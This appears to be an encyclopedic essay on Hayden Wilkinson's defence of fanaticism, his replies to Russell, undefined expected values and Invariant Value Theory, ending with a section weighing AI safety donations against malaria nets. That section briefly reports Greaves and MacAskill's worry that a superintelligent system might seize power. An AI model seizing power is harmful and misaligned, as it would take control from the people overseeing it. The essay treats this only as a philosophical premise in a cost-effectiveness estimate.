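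The argument relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same background lottery to two options never changes how they rank. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance. His proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on, so every prize is finite but the expected value is infinite.

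Wilkinson later gave a simple version of the proof. Toss one extra coin. Lottery H plays the St Petersburg game if the extra coin lands heads and pays nothing if it lands tails, while lottery T does the reverse. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains an exact copy of H, governed by the same coins. The combined totals are:

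| Probability | H here and H far away | T here and H far away |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

The pattern continues forever, and the right-hand column is better because it has 2 where the left-hand column has 0. Adding the same background to two equally good lotteries has made one of them better. Since stochastic dominance is very hard to give up, Russell concludes that either Separability is false or something besides the number of happy lives matters.

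Russell adapted the proof from work that Goodsell (2020) had brought into population ethics in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*. Goodsell's paper is about Anteriority, the principle that two lotteries are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances of existing and of each level of welfare. He shows that this principle also conflicts with central principles about the value of outcomes.

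Russell's objection to the Indology argument is more damaging to Wilkinson. The argument seems to assume that if one lottery would be no better than another whatever we learned, then it is no better now. Russell calls this principle Negative Reflection and proves that, together with stochastic dominance, it implies that fanaticism is false.

If fanaticism is true, we can construct games like the St Petersburg game that are better than any of their possible prizes. If two envelopes contain the results of two such games, played independently, and the second game has slightly better prizes, then the second envelope is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever finite prize we find in it, we would then prefer the first envelope, still sealed. Fanatics therefore also make judgements that they know they would reverse if they learned more, which Wilkinson had called deeply irrational in their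 opponents.

Negative Reflection also conflicts with the view that some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose a mountain hike and a theatre show are incomparable, and that adding a free sticker doesn't change this. One lottery gives the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Another lottery on the same toss gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. Stochastic dominance ranks the lottery with the sticker higher, although its outcome is not better on either heads or tails. This is awkward for Wilkinson in particular, because his work on infinite value allows that some worlds are incomparable.

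### What bounded utility has to give up

Theories with bounded utility satisfy both stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, so the Indology objection doesn't apply to them. One of the two forms Russell describes applies a bounded function to the total value of the world, as in the example with 1,000 in the denominator. This form violates Background Independence, so Wilkinson's more serious Egyptology objection still applies.

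The other form assigns a separate bounded utility to each region, such as our galaxy and a distant one, and adds these utilities together. It satisfies Background Independence and even Separability. But because each region's utility is bounded, adding happy lives far away may not make up for a large enough loss here. Totalists can't accept this, because for them it makes no difference where a life is lived.

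Russell considers a utility function that satisfies Background Independence and is bounded above, u(n) = −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same factor, so rankings never change. Utility never exceeds 0 however many happy lives there are, which avoids fanaticism about gains. But if miserable lives count as negative numbers, utility falls without limit, and the function is fanatical about losses. For example, it ranks a one-in-a-thousand chance of twenty miserable lives as worse than ten miserable lives for certain. Russell proves, with some further assumptions, that a theory must be fanatical about gains, losses or both if it satisfies Background Independence and the Sure Thing Principle and if losses in one place can always be offset elsewhere. The Sure Thing Principle lets us settle a comparison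 by considering finitely many possibilities in turn.

The broadest versions of the principles about distant events and new information count against fanaticism, while restricted versions support it. Russell finds every consistent combination strange, and he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. He objects that whatever makes the restricted versions plausible seems to support the broad ones too. In January 2025 *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's defence, also published Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, but Russell is the critic Wilkinson has answered at length.

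### The reply of 2024

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson concedes that the general form of Separability is false. He limits the principle to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options, so that we would learn nothing about the background from how an option turned out. He rejects limiting it instead to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, because that would still let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

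This restriction blocks Russell's counterexample, in which the same coins decide what happens here and in the distant galaxy. It also blocks Beckstead and Thomas's argument, in which the galaxy has extra people exactly when X succeeds. But it allows the argument with the Cauchy distribution, because that background, B, can be independent of both options. The risky option combined with B is better than the safe option combined with B, so by the restricted principle the risky option is better on its own. The argument therefore leads to fanaticism without using Negative Reflection.

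Wilkinson still has to explain why we should accept the restricted principle but not the general one. He rejects a strong version of the Sure Thing Principle that covers infinitely many possibilities, because it conflicts with fanaticism in much the same way as Negative Reflection does. He replaces it with the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle", which says that if one lottery would be better whatever the answer to a question, it is better now. This applies only if every possible answer leaves us with the same pair of lotteries, apart from a constant added to all their values. The principle covers an independent background, because learning its value just adds a constant to both options, but it doesn't cover the two envelopes, because each possible prize in the opened envelope leaves a different comparison. This seems a principled distinction, and it answers Russell's complaint that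 nothing supports the restricted version without also supporting the general one.

The restricted principle is very strong, however. As Wilkinson points out, the Cauchy argument works for any two lotteries with different expected values, so the principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything that expected value theory does. Anyone who thinks moderate risk aversion is reasonable, even at ordinary probabilities, must therefore reject the principle. The arguments for fanaticism promised in the 2020 paper were not supposed to depend on expected value theory. The Cauchy argument doesn't assume that theory, but its premises are nearly as strong.

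Defenders of bounded utility can accept the new Sure Thing Principle, because their theories satisfy it. To derive fanaticism from the principle, Wilkinson also needs Background Independence, the assumption that adding a constant to both options never changes which is better. A totalist with a bounded utility function already rejects that assumption.

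## Undefined expected value, longtermism and AI risk, 2019 to 2026

People who reject expected value theory usually want to leave room for risk aversion. Several philosophers, including Johanna Thoma, argue that this makes almost no practical difference, because luck evens out over a lifetime of choices, so even a risk-averse person should favour the option with the higher expected value. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* Wilkinson (2022) accepts that repetition often has this effect, but denies that it makes risk aversion pointless. Suppose $50 will either cure one person of blindness for certain or give a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. If utility is the square root of the number cured, the safe option stays better unless the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. Lara Buchak's rival theory can weight each possible gain by the square of the probability of getting at least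 that much. Wilkinson thinks this version switches to the gamble after 11 repetitions, but the theory's formula gives about 320,000, which helps his case. Repetition also doesn't settle a choice whose stakes are far larger than those of everything else a person will decide, such as whether to start a war. The argument against risk aversion assumes resolute choice, meaning that we should judge each decision by the best plan for the whole sequence. Wilkinson grants this for most of the paper, and finds further exceptions near the end of life if we drop it.

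In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* Wilkinson (2022) argues that followers of evidential decision theory can't use this defence in moral choices. On that theory, we should evaluate an option using the probabilities we would have if we learned that we had chosen it, even for outcomes the choice doesn't cause. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many people much like us face a similar choice, so our gambling is evidence that many of them gamble too. Across infinitely many independent gambles, the share that succeed is certain to match the probability of success. By the expansionist rule for infinite worlds, the option with the higher expected value is then certain to produce the better world, so no attitude to risk could favour the other option. The main assumption is that value adds up across the universe, with distant people counting fully. The argument also requires distant gambles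 to be nearly independent of ours, which is reasonable for rescues at sea but not for Dyson's Wager, where everyone wins or loses together.

### A future with no expected value

Both papers take it for granted that our options have expected values. Wilkinson questions this in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, and it causes trouble for anyone who accepts three claims:

- Impartiality: the value of a life doesn't depend on when or where someone lives it.
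- Additivity: one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the lives in it is at least as great.
- Expected value theory.

Impartiality and Additivity together are slightly broader than totalism, because they allow giving extra weight to people who are badly off. The trouble arises even if every possible outcome has finite value, so it is separate from the problem of infinite worlds.

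The Pasadena game shows how it arises. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses fixes the prize:

| First heads on toss | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

If we add the terms in the last column in the order 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, the total is about 0.693. If we follow each positive term with two negative ones, 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, the same terms total about 0.347. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so we can reach any total by choosing the right order. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so expected value theory can't rank the game against any certain prize, or even rank two identical Pasadena games as equally good.

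Even a lottery with a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a Pasadena game has no expected value, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. So the mere possibility that somebody will one day play such a game with lives at stake may be enough to leave our options without expected values. Wilkinson doesn't put much weight on this argument, because we may know that physics rules the game out. And even if we should give some probability to every possible outcome, it doesn't follow that we should give some to every possible lottery.

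His better argument is a model of the distant future. Beyond some date, perhaps a thousand years away and perhaps a billion, we have no specific evidence about what will happen. By then life may have spread to clusters so far apart that, as the universe expands, nothing that happens in one can ever affect another. Suppose each cluster has the same chance per year of dying out, and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. Suppose also that the total value of the future is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, added together, and that the average cluster-year is as likely to be bad as good. Wilkinson represents the result with a simpler lottery that he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of each value v is:

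p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

Here a and b are positive constants. Multiplying a very large value by 100 only divides the probability of a future at least that good by ten. The probabilities fall too slowly to offset the growth in value, so good futures contribute positive infinity to the expected value and bad ones contribute negative infinity.

However, the model produces this curve only if clusters die and reproduce at exactly the same rate. If they reproduce faster, there is a positive chance that life never ends, which brings back the infinite values that Wilkinson wanted to leave out. If they die faster, the expected number of cluster-years starting from one cluster is finite and equals 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the death rate and λ the reproduction rate. Uncertainty about the rates makes the argument work again. If μ − λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some small number, the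 average of 1/(μ − λ) is infinite, and the future again has no expected value.

Sceptics may doubt that growth can continue for so long, or think that a single disaster could destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that we can't be certain of either, and that any positive probability for the model is enough. He accepts that good futures are probably more likely than bad ones, since people will usually try to make their descendants happy, but this only makes the curve lopsided, and both sides are still infinite. The argument fails for anyone who is certain of some limit, however high, on how good or bad the future could be, though few of us could honestly claim that certainty.

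If Wilkinson is right, the three claims imply that no available act is better than any other. Saving a child's life would be no better than doing nothing, because the expected value of the future would be undefined either way.

### How to rank such futures

One way to avoid undefined expected values is to use a utility function that flattens out for very good and very bad outcomes. Wilkinson's own example, the square root, isn't quite flat enough to give the Aquila game a defined expected utility, but a cube root is, and so is any bounded function. This is an unexpected argument for giving up risk neutrality, and Wilkinson asks whether the problem can be solved without doing so.

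The strengthened form of Mark Colyvan's Relative Expectation Theory orders the outcomes of two lotteries from worst to best, compares those at the same position, such as the medians, and averages the differences. If saving a child adds the same value to every outcome, the average difference is positive, so saving the child is better. But when we compare the Aquila game with a guaranteed value of 0, the average difference is the game's expected value, which is undefined. The theory therefore can't rank options that change the probability of human extinction. Kenny Easwaran's Weak Expectation Theory values a lottery by the average result of playing it many times. That gives the Pasadena game a value of about 0.693, but the average result of the Aquila game never converges.

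Wilkinson proposes Invariant Value Theory. We cut off the best and worst outcomes, with the same small probability ε at each end, and add up the rest as usual. The value of the lottery O is the limit as ε shrinks to zero:

IV(O) = lim_{ε→0} ∫_ε^{1−ε} v_O(P) dP

v_O(P) is the value that lies a fraction P of the way along the lottery's outcomes, from worst to best. In the Aquila game the two sides cancel at every ε, so its value is 0, and the same game with one extra life saved is worth one life more. Lopsided games have no finite limit, so for those Wilkinson applies the same trimming to the differences between two options. Option A is at least as good as option B if:

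lim_{ε→0} ∫_ε^{1−ε} [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP ≥ 0

This version gives an answer in all five kinds of choice he tests, including choices that affect the present, the chance of survival and the quality of the future at once. Wilkinson said in his 2022 working paper that no existing theory could compare such options, but in the published article he accepts that two already could, Easwaran's from 2014 and Meacham's from 2019.

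The result for the Aquila game depends on trimming both ends equally. If we cut off half as much probability from the top as from the bottom, the game becomes infinitely good, and if we do the reverse, it becomes infinitely bad. Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming values every symmetrical lottery at its midpoint. This is a good reason for anyone who already thinks the two sides should cancel, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the game has no defined value.

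The theory also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes how they rank. For example, a game that leans towards good futures ranks above a guaranteed value of 0. But if we toss a coin and play a very miserable game on tails, it can be better to get 0 on heads than to play the good game. In *Flummoxing expectations* Wilkinson (2024) sets out the theory in more general terms and proves that any theory that keeps Independence in every case must violate other conditions that are, taken together, no less plausible. He also points out that expected utility theory can't even rank the Pasadena game below the Altadena game, which turns out better however the coin lands.

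The most striking consequence of Wilkinson's model for longtermists is that if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, any increase in the probability of human survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. This is a stronger claim than fanaticism, which requires only that a large enough payoff can make up for a tiny probability. If bad futures are slightly more likely, any increase in the probability of survival is worse than any finite loss. Human survival would therefore go from infinitely bad to infinitely good if the chance that the average future life is good rose from 49% to 51%. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on so small a change. Wilkinson calls the result "only suggestive", since the real future may be too complicated for even his theory to rank.

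### Malaria nets and AI safety

Other philosophers have mostly used Wilkinson's work to defend ordinary expected value reasoning about the future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that, in the most important decisions we face, every near-best option overall is also near-best for the far future. They think one of the most plausible objections is that their view means pursuing tiny chances of enormous benefits. Part of their reply is that the drawbacks of avoiding such fanaticism may be too great. Their 2021 working paper cites Beckstead and Thomas on this point, and the Global Priorities Institute's summary also cites Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism.

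The same reasoning supports work on AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill worry that a superintelligent system might seize power, or might help a dictator to keep it forever. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending then has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing one. For the number of future lives at stake, we can use the lowest of their three estimates, 10^14, which is ten billion people per century for a million years. They put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $4,000. If a small donation to AI safety has a proportional effect, the comparison is:

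| | $1 billion | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing an AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected future lives saved | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Lives saved by malaria nets instead | 250,000 | 2.5 |

By expected value, AI safety is 4,000 times better at either scale.

Only some of the probabilities in this example are tiny. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be cautious. The median estimate was 5% in both surveys they cite, one from 2008 of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks and one from 2018 of 352 AI researchers. Taking a 5% danger seriously doesn't require fanaticism. Even the 1-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion would buy is larger than the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, for which people sensibly wear helmets. But a person who gives $10,000 has a 99.99999999% chance of making no difference and could instead have saved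 two or three people from malaria, so fanaticism matters much more for this donor than for a government.

Even if the donor accepts fanaticism, it doesn't follow that AI safety is the better choice. Fanaticism implies that some number of future lives is large enough for a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving them to be better than saving 2.5 people for certain, but it doesn't imply that 10^14 is large enough. Under expected value theory, any number over 25 billion is enough. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, which is also a fanatical view, the number must exceed 2.5 × 10^20, so the nets are far better.

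The estimates could also be wrong. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance, $100 would save an expected 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to believe this, but admit there is no hard quantitative evidence about how cost-effective AI safety work is. If a project were as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected benefit would be zero however many lives were at stake.

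*A case against strong longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is a mistake to prefer highly speculative projects with tiny chances of improving the far future to the most effective near-term work. It contrasts these projects with ones supported by robust considerations. The essay concedes that none of its points is enough on its own to refute strong longtermism. Still, Wilkinson's arguments don't answer this objection, because they take the tiny probability as given, while a donor has to estimate it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an estimate can be reasonable without being provable. Their reply is more convincing for a large research programme than for a donor who can't tell a chance of one in ten billion from no chance at all.

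The comparison is harder still because the table assumes a finite expected number of future lives, and that number is undefined if there is any chance that Wilkinson's model is right. Under Invariant Value Theory, the donor would have to ask which donation does more for the far future, and the 2.5 lives would at most break a tie. Nets could conceivably still be the better choice, since healthier societies may also be more stable, though Greaves and MacAskill doubt that nets are the best way to help the far future.

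Wilkinson did not make these calculations about AI. His examples of improving the far future are pandemic prevention and the reform of political institutions. He has published little about his own views on AI. He made a submission on AI governance to the Australian Human Rights Commission in 2019 and gave a talk on global priorities research in 2022, but in his main papers he neither estimates the risk from AI nor ranks AI safety against other causes.
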